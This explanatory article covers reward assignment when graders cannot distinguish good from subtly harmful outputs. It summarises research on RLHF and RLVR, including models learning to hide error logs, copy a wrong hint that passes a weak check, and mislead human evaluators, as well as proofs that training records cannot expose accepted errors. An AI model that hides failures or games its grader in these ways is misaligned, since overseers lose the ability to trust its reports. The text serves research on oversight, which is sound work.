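# How to assign reward to outputs the grader cannot tell apart from harmful ones

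## What does it mean that a grader cannot tell good outputs from harmful ones?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies use it on large language models after the models have learned to predict text. The method depends on a grader, human or automated, that can score outputs correctly, and for much of the work that models now do, such a grader is hard to find. For example, a coding model might submit a patch (a small change to a program) that passes every test. The patch may be sound, or it may contain a security hole that no test checks for. Whoever runs the training still has to score the patch or leave it unscored, and that choice affects what the model writes afterwards.

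### How reward training works

The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible outputs y. In each training step, the training program samples one or more outputs from this distribution, a grader gives each a score without an explanation, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Reinforcement is only this change in probability.

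The grader can be a person, a test suite or another model. People are slow and expensive, so developers often have them compare a limited number of output pairs, then train a reward model to predict scores that fit those choices. Developers usually assume that a person prefers output y to output y′ with probability σ(β(G(y) − G(y′))). Here G is the real worth of an output, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better output. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a program such as a test suite supplies the score, it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

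A common training method for both is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several outputs for the same prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The optimizer then raises or lowers each output's probability in proportion to its advantage. Suppose the policy writes eight patches for one bug, of which five pass the tests (reward 1) and three fail (reward 0). The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing patch gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. If one of the five passing patches contains a security hole, it gets +0.77 like the other four. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy.

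Most training runs also subtract a KL penalty from the average reward that the optimizer maximizes. The penalty is a constant times the distance between the policy's output probabilities and those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. It discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well, but it depends only on probabilities and carries no information about which outputs are harmful.

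### When two outputs look the same

A grader cannot tell a good output y from a harmful output y′ when it gets the same usable information from both. Let o(y) be the information the grader can use from y, including the visible text, test results and logs. The grader computes the reward from o(y), so r(y) = f(o(y)) for some function f. If o(y) = o(y′), then r(y) = r(y′), whatever f is. If the grader scores partly at random, the two outputs are equally likely to get any given reward. No change to the scoring formula can therefore separate them, and the only remedy is to change the information the grader gets from them.

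An unclear class is a set of outputs that all look acceptable and alike to the grader, though some are good and some are harmful. The harmful outputs are called accepted errors because the grader accepts them even though they fail the real goal or do hidden damage.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches a model when the grader cannot tell good outputs from harmful ones. Its simplest example is an assistant that installs graphics drivers by typing commands while a person reads the log. The assistant can send error messages to /dev/null, which discards text on Unix systems. A log without errors might mean that the assistant left the system alone, or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the message. If the person tends to assume that a clean log means nothing failed, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

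In the general version the person forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which course of events s′ lies behind an observation o, and scores the observation by the average worth of those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′.

Lang and colleagues show that when each course of events produces one fixed observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparison data recovers G_obs, up to an added constant. Two courses of events that look alike have the same G_obs by construction, however much their real values differ. The difference between G_obs and G is called the overestimation error when G_obs is higher and the underestimation error when it is lower.

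### Missing information, missing time, missing skill

A grader can end up in this position for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes the grader never sees the information that would distinguish a good output from a harmful one. This is true of the driver log, and of a patch that calls a library the reviewer cannot open. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for finding harmful steps in models' written reasoning, two models' final answers received different safety labels on seven queries. On two of the seven, the model with the safer label had the higher proportion of harmful reasoning steps, in one case 62.5% against 41.7%. A grader who reads only final answers cannot see this. Two cases show that this happens, but they are too few to estimate how often.

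Sometimes the grader has all the information needed to tell two outputs apart but not enough time to read it. A reviewer with ten minutes for a four-thousand-line patch will look at the summary, the tests and a few suspicious places. If two patches differ only in a line the reviewer doesn't read, the reviewer cannot tell them apart.

Sometimes the grader reads every line but lacks the skill to see what is wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know about timing attacks, in which an intruder learns a password from how long the program takes to reject guesses, will pass code that is open to one, even if given more logs or more time.

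One rough way to find out whether the grader lacks information, time or skill is to show them the hidden material and see whether their verdicts change, then extend the deadline and check again. If neither makes a difference, the grader probably lacks skill. In practice the causes overlap, since a more skilled grader needs less time and information. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats them together. It predicts that more capable models will produce code and scientific analyses that supervisors find too long or too difficult to evaluate accurately. It adds that a reward model trained on these flawed judgments can learn to systematically approve subtly incorrect or harmful outputs. The grader's blind spot then affects every output the reward model scores.

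### Noise and doubt are easier problems

Graders also misread, get tired and click the wrong button. If the resulting mistakes are random, more data corrects for them. Suppose a rater picks the better of two patches only 60% of the time. After a thousand comparisons, the observed rate should be within about three percentage points of 60%, clearly above 50%. Under the choice model given earlier, the difference in worth follows from the rate: β(G(y) − G(y′)) = ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. More generally, if the rater sees everything and errs in this random way, the choice probabilities determine the worth of every output up to an added constant. Skalse and colleagues proved this result, and Lang and colleagues restate it.

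When the two patches look identical, the rater picks each of them half the time. More comparisons measure that 50% more precisely, which makes the trainer more certain of the false conclusion that the patches are worth the same.

This problem also differs from doubt that the grader is aware of. A reviewer who marks patch 17 "not sure about the encryption here" gives the trainer something to act on, for example by sending the patch to a specialist. The difficult outputs are the ones the grader approves without any doubt. A grader may also know that about one in ten approved patches is bad without knowing which ones. That rate is useful, as the arithmetic below will show, but it doesn't help the grader separate the bad patches from the good.

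### A current case: judging research proposals

Using stronger models as graders may not fix the shortage of skill, and the best evidence for this comes from research evaluation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. It also caps how often any proposal appears, which leaves 92 pairs.

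The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind a label matched it an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the uncertainty on each model's score is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance, and no other model is reliably above it. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agentic tasks.

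Some of the failures look like grading on appearance. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question printed above it, despite being instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that the comparison with humans was uneven, because the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after discussion. Researchers working alone also did badly. Over all pairs from the same question, before any discussion or filtering, a researcher's preference agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time.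 Only strong-confidence judgments made after discussion clearly beat chance, at 68%, while every other combination of confidence and discussion ranged from 42% to 59%. So the researchers' confidence was informative only after they had discussed their judgments with a colleague. Most graders in a training run, human or model, work alone and fast, so the 53% is at least as relevant here as the 77%. Some of the disagreement may also reflect different opinions about what good research is, in which case there is no correct answer for a grader to miss.

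Models do much better where an outcome can be scored. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with less than half the experimental computing (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks measure different things, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the results fit a worrying pattern in which models improve at producing work faster than people or models improve at judging the parts of it that have no measurable result.

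### A running example

Suppose a coding model has written 100 patches that pass all the grader's checks. Ninety are good and ten contain a hidden security flaw. Each good patch is worth +1 to its users, and each flawed one is worth −20. Using all 100 yields 90 − 200 = −110, while discarding them all yields 0. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Call the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors the bad share, q. Here q is 10%. The average value of a patch is

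(1 − q) · 1 − q · 20 = 1 − 21q,

which is zero at q = 1/21, about 4.8%. Below that break-even share, using the whole batch beats discarding it. With a benefit g per good output and a damage h per bad one, the break-even share is g/(g + h), so it depends heavily on the damage. If a flaw cost only 5, the break-even share would be about 17% and the same 100 patches would be worth +40. If it cost 200, even one flawed patch in 200 would be just enough to make the batch worth discarding.

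In this example, a grader that is correct 90 percent of the time loses 110 points. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related criticism of how developers test reward models. The standard measure is how often the reward model ranks two outputs correctly, so every wrong ranking counts the same, although some errors do no damage in training and a few even help. Measures that weighted errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

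If the grader knows that one patch in ten is flawed but not which, the formula for G_obs gives each patch −1.1. This is the correct average, but it is 2.1 too low for each good patch and 18.9 too high for each flawed one. A grader who believes that only one in a hundred is flawed gets +0.79 and approves the whole batch. A more accurate estimate of q can therefore correct the sign of the reward for the whole class, but it can't identify the ten bad patches. That requires an audit, a more expensive check that reveals whether an accepted output is really good. In the example, an audit costs 0.5 per patch.

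Using a fixed set of 100 patches doesn't change how many of them are bad, but rewarding them changes the policy that writes the next 100. The bad share can therefore change after it is measured. If it rises from 4% to 20%, the value of a batch falls from 96 − 80 = +16 to 80 − 400 = −320. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides outputs into accepted good ones, accepted bad ones ("hacks") and rejected ones. In one of its numerical experiments, each group starts with a third of the probability, so the grader accepts two thirds of outputs and half of those are bad. If every accepted output earns the same reward, average reward depends only on the acceptance rate. It would stay the same even if the policy replaced all its good patches with flawed ones that the grader accepts, so the reward does not stop the bad share from growing during training.

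Lang and colleagues note that a person who always knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it could in principle score it correctly on average, even without seeing anything, because their beliefs would change with the policy. They call this case unrealistic, and it plainly is for a model that changes with every update.

That leaves the trainer with a choice of rules for the unclear class:

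- Give each output the reward its appearance earns.
- Score each output by the worst value, or nearly the worst, that is consistent with the evidence (pessimism).
- Use a reward model's own uncertainty to decide which outputs to distrust.
- Penalize the whole class, good outputs included.
- Leave these outputs out of the training update, so that they earn neither reward nor penalty directly (dropping).
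- Pay the policy for declining, that is, for answering "I don't know" or refusing the task.
- Favor the outputs that the policy itself produces most confidently.
- Where many outputs score the same, fix the choice among them by a rule or make it random.
- Buy audits for some of the outputs, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) does on a limited budget during GRPO training.

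## What does training do if such outputs get the reward their appearance earns?

By default, most reward training gives outputs the reward their appearance earns. In the running example, each of the 100 patches earns +1, although users lose 110 points from the batch. Training then adjusts the policy that writes the next batch, so later losses depend on whether the reward makes flawed patches more or less common.

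### Overestimates and underestimates

Lang and colleagues answer this for a policy that has adapted to its grader as fully as possible. With G for real worth and G_obs for apparent worth, as before, the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ for a course of events s are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),  E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

A grader who expects only one flawed patch in a hundred values every patch at +0.79. This overestimates each flawed patch by 20.79 and underestimates each good one by 0.21. Averaged over the whole batch, the overestimates come to 2.08 and the underestimates to 0.19. The difference, 1.89, is the gap between the apparent average of +0.79 and the true average of −1.10.

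The same identity holds for any policy. If J(π) is the average real worth of what policy π produces, J_obs(π) is the average apparent worth, and Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the average errors, then

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Standard RLHF with unlimited data favors the policy with the highest J_obs. Better work raises J_obs, but so does anything that makes the grader overestimate more or underestimate less. Lang and colleagues define two failures accordingly, each relative to a reference policy:

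- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but also a lower J.

Overjustification is the less familiar of the two because it leaves the grader better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can meet both simply because training reinforced certain outputs.

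Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that each course of events produces one fixed observation. Suppose a policy π* is optimal but doesn't look optimal to the grader, while another policy π_obs looks optimal but isn't. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, its gap J_obs − J is larger. By the identity above, its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ is also larger, so either Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

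The theorem extends to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It does not apply when the best policy also looks best, and it does not estimate how large the errors are.

### Trusting and suspicious readers of a log

The example of the assistant that installs graphics drivers shows both failures in numbers. In Lang and colleagues' version, installing the drivers is worth 1. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead, because the user dislikes concealment. If the installation succeeds half the time, trying with an ordinary log is worth 1 + 5 − 2.5 = 3.5 on average, trying with errors hidden is worth 3, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1.

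If a log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let w be the probability that the reader assigns to a hidden failure. Such a log then appears to be worth (1 − w) · 1 + w · (−5) = 1 − 6w, while an openly logged failure is worth −4. Hiding looks better when 1 − 6w > −4, or w < 5/6. So even a reader who suspects that four in five of these logs conceal a failure still teaches the assistant to conceal failures. At w = 0.5, hiding appears to be worth 4.5 but is really worth 3, which is deceptive inflation.

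If concealment is penalized r points more than an open failure, a suspicion above 5/(5 + r) is enough to make hiding unattractive. At r = 20, that threshold is 20%.

More suspicion is not always better, though. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and the reader's suspicion is 90%. The assistant should now stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But the silent log appears to be worth 1 − 5.4 = −4.4, while trying openly both is and appears to be worth −2.5. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure scores better than a silent log that looks suspicious. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points per task compared with stopping.

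In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to it. A "verbose" option also records success, but produces a long log the user would rather not see. Success is worth 5 (or 4 with the long log) and failure −1. If success and failure are equally likely, the quiet installation is worth 2 on average, the verbose one 1.5, and skipping NumPy 0.

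Let t be the reader's trust, the probability that silence indicates a quiet success. Skipping the installation appears to be worth 5t. At t = 0.9, the reader gives the assistant 4.5 points for skipping, and training teaches it to skip. At t = 0.1, skipping appears to be worth only 0.5, so the verbose installation wins and training teaches needless verbosity. The switch comes at t = 0.3. The quiet installation is the best choice, but it does not win at any level of trust, so teaching the reader to trust the log more accurately cannot fix the problem. When the quiet installation succeeds, its log looks exactly like the log from skipping, and when it fails, the log shows an error.

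Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of simulated readers and found that the switch points matched the predictions exactly in the CUDA example and with four exceptions in the NumPy one. In further examples, the best-looking policy hides bad luck and accepts a loss to reveal good luck, even though it controls neither. All of these examples have only a handful of states and a reader whose beliefs never change. A real user would eventually notice that NumPy was missing, but a hidden security flaw can stay unnoticed for much longer.

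### When the bad share grows

The theorem describes an idealized policy that maximizes appearance perfectly. It does not establish whether an ordinary training run moves toward accepted errors or away from them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin derive which way training moves at each moment.

Their grader gives every output a reward of 1 or 0 and never rejects a good one. Let p_good be the probability that the policy produces a good output, and p_bad the probability that it produces a bad one that the grader accepts. The acceptance rate is p = p_good + p_bad, and the share of accepted outputs that are bad is q = p_bad/p. They model training as moving the policy's parameters continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. Then p never falls, but q can rise or fall.

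For each group of outputs, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. This is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability by the largest percentage. The derivation follows the log odds z = ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln p_bad − ln p_good, which rise exactly when q does. If g is the gradient of p, then

dz/dt = (s_bad − s_good) · g.

Both accepted groups contribute to g in proportion to their size, so g = p[(1 − q)s_good + q·s_bad]. Since all probabilities add up to one, any gain in acceptance is an equal loss in rejection, so g = −(1 − p)s_rejected as well. Adding 1 − p times the first expression to p times the second gives g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_good + q·s_bad − s_rejected]. Substituting this into the equation for z yields

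dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [ (s_bad − s_good) · (s_good − s_rejected) + q·|s_bad − s_good|² ].

The bad share grows exactly when the square bracket is positive. The bracket's second term, which Moya and colleagues call "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors earn reward like everything else the grader accepts, so training pushes the policy toward producing more of them, and the push is proportional to their share.

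The first term is "correctness-to-hack leakage", and it can be positive or negative. Suppose rejected patches handle too few special cases, good patches handle enough, and flawed patches handle the most, with the security hole in the extra code. Updates that move the policy from rejected patches toward good ones add special-case code, which also favors flawed patches over good ones, so leakage is positive. If flawed patches instead resemble rejected ones more than good patches do, leakage is negative, and learning to pass the grader's checks also reduces the bad share.

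When leakage is negative, the bad share grows if it is above a break-even value, which equals the size of the leakage divided by |s_bad − s_good|². As the bad share grows, hack bias gets stronger. This feedback loop does not necessarily run away, because the directions s also change as the policy changes.

The simplest case is a single prompt with one output in each group, where training can adjust each output's score separately. The equation then reduces to dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_bad − p_good), so the accepted output that is already more common grows relative to the other, and a bad share of 10% would shrink. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so its leakage can be quite different.

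Correct outputs also don't always become rarer as the bad share grows, because acceptance rises at the same time. They become rarer only when p · dq/dt is greater than (1 − q) · dp/dt, meaning the shift toward errors outweighs the gain from passing more often.

### Starting at 10, 30 and 50 percent

Moya and colleagues tested the equation in a simulation where they knew the right label for every output. It has eight prompts, each with 16 good outputs, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected outputs. Each output has four numerical features, and the policy learns a weight for each feature. The grader accepts two thirds of outputs at the start. With the features they chose, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the initial break-even share is 25%.

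| Starting bad share | Hack bias plus leakage at the start | Probability of a correct output during training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | 1.2 − 1 = +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | 2.0 − 1 = +1.0 | Falls |

Average reward rose in all three runs. A policy built from a small neural network gave the same pattern.

Moya and colleagues then held the starting bad share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected outputs. When leakage started at +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. At −1 the decline came later, and at −3 correctness kept improving. Training can therefore succeed or fail from the same measured bad share, depending on what the rejected outputs look like. To predict whether the bad share will rise or fall, a trainer must also estimate leakage, which requires knowing which accepted outputs are bad.

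These simulations count correct outputs, which is too lenient when errors do more damage than successes do good. Suppose the 100 accepted patches of the running example came from 150 attempts. If training raises acceptance to all 150 and cuts the bad share from 10% to 8%, good patches rise from 90 to 138 and flawed ones from 10 to 12. The batch is then worth 138 − 240 = −102. This is a large improvement by the table's measure, but users lose almost as much as before.

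### A language model that learned to copy a hint

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt contains six digits and a table of rules for replacing each digit with two others, so a correct answer has twelve digits. The grader checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten contain at least one mistake, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

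The model first learned from demonstrations, 30% of them correct, 30% copied from the hint and 40% rejected. It then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, without a KL penalty, using two prompts per round and eight outputs per prompt. On test prompts, averaged over five runs, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The bad share of accepted outputs rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Each measure moved in the same direction in all five runs. With demonstrations that were 40% correct, 40% copied and 20% rejected, training led to 98.8% acceptance and 0.5% correctness.

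If 97.8% of the accepted patches in the running example were bad, a batch of 100 would be worth about −1,954, but the run would look nearly perfect to anyone watching only the reward.

The setup favors this outcome. The researchers put the shortcut in every prompt and taught the model to use it beforehand, and more than half of the model's accepted outputs were already wrong when reinforcement learning began. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how quickly training can displace correct answers, since 320 sampled outputs were enough to displace almost all of them. But it is weak evidence of how often a model would find such a shortcut unaided, or of what would happen if only a few percent of accepted outputs were wrong at the start.

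### Human graders

The best-known evidence on human graders is older and now in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

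Wen and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters. They trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built for this task and another with a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For programming, any program that passed the two easiest tests earned the reward. They wanted this reward to resemble human checking, and a pilot study had found that people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

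Then 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

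| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors didn't come from reduced effort. But the later programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the later arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their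 invented evidence was more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in that study's code. They believe the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may account for much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims, though they call their own evidence partial in the ICLR blog version.

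One corrected experiment doesn't refute the whole study, but it makes the study's percentages unreliable as estimates of what normal RLHF does. Even without bugs, the programming result wouldn't generalize far, because a reward for passing two easy tests creates a large class of unclear outputs by design. A rise in accepted errors is much less surprising there than under a reward model trained on careful human judgments.

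### Can the training record expose the errors?

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, find the accepted errors by studying the run itself, for example by looking for odd patterns in the rewards or in how the policy changed. This holds even with a record of every prompt, output and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. The record lacks only information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts.

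Here, a labeling is any way of marking outputs as correct or incorrect that never marks a rejected output as correct. Many labelings fit the same verdicts, and the proofs compare them.

- Proposition 4.1 concerns detection. The record has the same probability distribution whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are errors. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in both cases.
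- Proposition 4.2 concerns identification. For any method of labeling a given accepted output from the record, there is a labeling that fits the verdicts and makes the method wrong at least half the time. This holds even if the developer knows that errors exist.
- Proposition 4.3 concerns control. No method that adjusts training on the basis of the record can guarantee, under every labeling, that accepted errors become less probable while good outputs do not.

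All three proofs compare two training runs that differ only in which accepted outputs are correct. Both runs start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, so they draw the same first prompt and output, receive the same reward, and make the same update. The second step then also starts from identical policies, so the runs' records stay identical throughout training. A detector that reads those records must give the same answer for both runs.

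For control, let the second labeling swap the two accepted groups, so that every good output counts as an error and every accepted error as good. Training changes the policy in the same way under both labelings. But success under the first requires the accepted errors to become less probable while the good outputs do not, and success under the second requires the reverse. No update can satisfy both requirements.

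In the running example, the swap turns 90 good and 10 flawed patches into 10 good and 90 flawed. A developer who knows that the bad share is about 10% can rule that out, but this knowledge isn't enough to guarantee control. Suppose the policy gives all 100 patches equal probability and any ten of them might be the flawed ones. A guaranteed correction would have to lower the total probability of every possible set of ten without lowering that of the remaining 90. This is impossible because, averaged over all such sets, the first condition requires the total probability of the 100 patches to fall, which the second rules out.

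Moya and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a penalty that discourages the policy from settling where average reward changes steeply. In their simulation, training without the penalty both reduced errors and preserved good outputs at every recorded moment under one labeling, and at none under the swapped one. With the strongest penalty they tried, training never achieved both under the first labeling, and did so less than a quarter of the time under the swapped one. Adjusting the penalty changed which labeling benefited, and a developer could not tell from the record which labeling was true.

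The KL penalty has the same limitation, but it does restrict how far training can move the policy. If training starts at the reference model with acceptance p₀ and the penalty has weight β, the policy's divergence from the reference stays below (1 − p₀)/β, and the probability of an accepted error can change by at most the square root of half that amount. For p₀ = 2/3, this allows a change of 41 percentage points at β = 1 and 13 points at β = 10. The same bound also limits how much training can reduce the probability of an accepted error.

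If a policy can set every output's probability separately, it maximizes reward minus the penalty by multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Accepted outputs all have r = 1, so they get the same factor, and the bad share for each prompt stays the same as in the reference model. In the running example, it would stay at 10%, and every 100 accepted patches would still lose 110 points.

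### What would escape the proof

The three propositions rule out guarantees that hold under every labeling, but a particular monitor can still do well under the true one. The proofs require that the competing labelings all remain possible and that nothing in training distinguishes them. Allowing the grader to reject some good outputs does not help, since this only adds labelings.

Knowledge about the task can rule out labelings. In the digit experiment, the prompts contain the digits and the replacement rules, so anyone who understands the instructions can work out the full answer and see that the copied hint is wrong. The record contained everything needed to catch the errors, but the grader didn't use it. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that a patch returns the expected test results without computing them can flag it using general knowledge of programming, which the rewards did not supply.

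The result therefore shows only that the verdicts alone, however many there are, are not enough to detect reward hacking from a training run, not that nobody can detect it. When a capable reviewer could judge the outputs, the practical lesson is to use that reviewer's knowledge. When even the best available reviewer cannot judge them, someone has to bring in new information, such as additional tests or the audits that Moya and colleagues use to reverse the decline in the digit task.

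### Knowing what the grader believes

Standard RLHF treats the reader as having seen everything, which causes part of the problem in the log examples. A trainer who knew what the reader could see and what they believed might be able to correct for this. Lang and colleagues work out how much that would help when the reader's beliefs are known exactly and comparisons are unlimited.

Let B be the table of beliefs, with one row for each possible observation, giving the probabilities that the reader assigns to the courses of events behind it. Multiplying B by the list of true values G gives the value that each observation appears to have. Theorem 5.2 states that another list of values G̃ fits all the reader's choices exactly when

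G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. B · G′ must be zero, so that the change is invisible in every observation's apparent value. And G′ must be a sum of rewards for the individual states that events pass through, because Lang and colleagues assume that true values have this form. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity.

The running example has a large ambiguity. Suppose the trainer knows that the grader expects 10% of accepted patches to be flawed, and the feedback shows that an accepted patch appears to be worth −1.1. Values of +1 for a good patch and −20 for a flawed one fit this, but values of about −3.44 and +20, respectively, fit equally well.

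The CUDA example has the same problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the reader's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the reader considers them equally likely, adding 100 points to success with error messages off and subtracting 100 from success with them on changes none of the reader's choices. A learner that settled on those values would strongly prefer to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the reader. The NumPy example is not ambiguous, because other logs determine the value of stopping early, and the value of a quiet success then follows from how the reader rates the silent log.

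Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with training that accounts for the reader's beliefs. They used simulated readers and a one-point penalty for hidden errors or verbose logs.

| Task and chance of success | Reader's belief about a silent log | Best action | Standard RLHF learns to | Belief-aware training learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install with an open log | Hide errors | Hide errors |
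| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Stop after the drivers | Install with an open log | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Install quietly | Skip the installation | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install quietly | Install verbosely | Install quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best action in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second row to luck, because the ambiguity was still there. The theory predicts success in the other two, the NumPy cases, which include the quiet installation that standard RLHF could not learn at any level of trust.

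Applying this outside a simulation would be hard because people differ in what they believe, and nobody holds a separate belief about every possible history of a large computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling people's expectations about a few features that matter to them. Precision is less of an obstacle, since they prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as there is no ambiguity.

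When the feedback is still ambiguous, the trainer has to choose among values that fit it equally well, and a bad choice can produce a worse policy than rewarding appearance would have. Lang and colleagues propose looking for learning methods that act conservatively under this uncertainty, which is the idea behind pessimism.

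## What does it mean to assume the worst, and when does that help?

Pessimism means scoring an output by its worst plausible value. Researchers developed it mainly for situations where some outputs have too few ratings to trust, and it works well there and has strong proofs behind it. It does little about outputs the grader cannot tell apart from harmful ones, because their ratings can be plentiful and still wrong. A stronger form considers every reward function that fits the ratings. This guards against hidden flaws but tends to reject good outputs along with bad ones.

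### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Reward training is usually "online", meaning that the grader keeps scoring new outputs. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a dataset collected beforehand. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as settings where this is useful, because a learner that explored freely would be experimenting on patients and students. Training a language model on a stored set of human comparisons is also offline.

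With a fixed dataset, picking the output with the highest estimated value favors outputs whose value is overestimated, even if each estimate is right on average. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows this with a set of actions that are all truly worth zero. Suppose there are ten, and each rating has a random error of about one point. Nine actions have 100 ratings each, so their averages are off by about 0.1. The tenth has a single rating. It has the highest average about 44% of the time, and when it does, its estimated value averages about 0.9.

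When an action is overrated, online training corrects the mistake because the policy tries the action and gets a new score. Offline training lacks this correction, and the problem is worse for actions missing from the dataset, because a neural network has to extrapolate their values from other actions.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The standard remedy is to choose the output with the highest lower confidence bound:

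score(a) = μ̂(a) − Γ(a).

Here μ̂(a) is the average rating of output a, and Γ(a) is a margin of error. The margins must be wide enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its margin. Online algorithms often add Γ so that the policy tries unfamiliar actions and learns about them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline learning subtracts Γ because it cannot collect the missing data.

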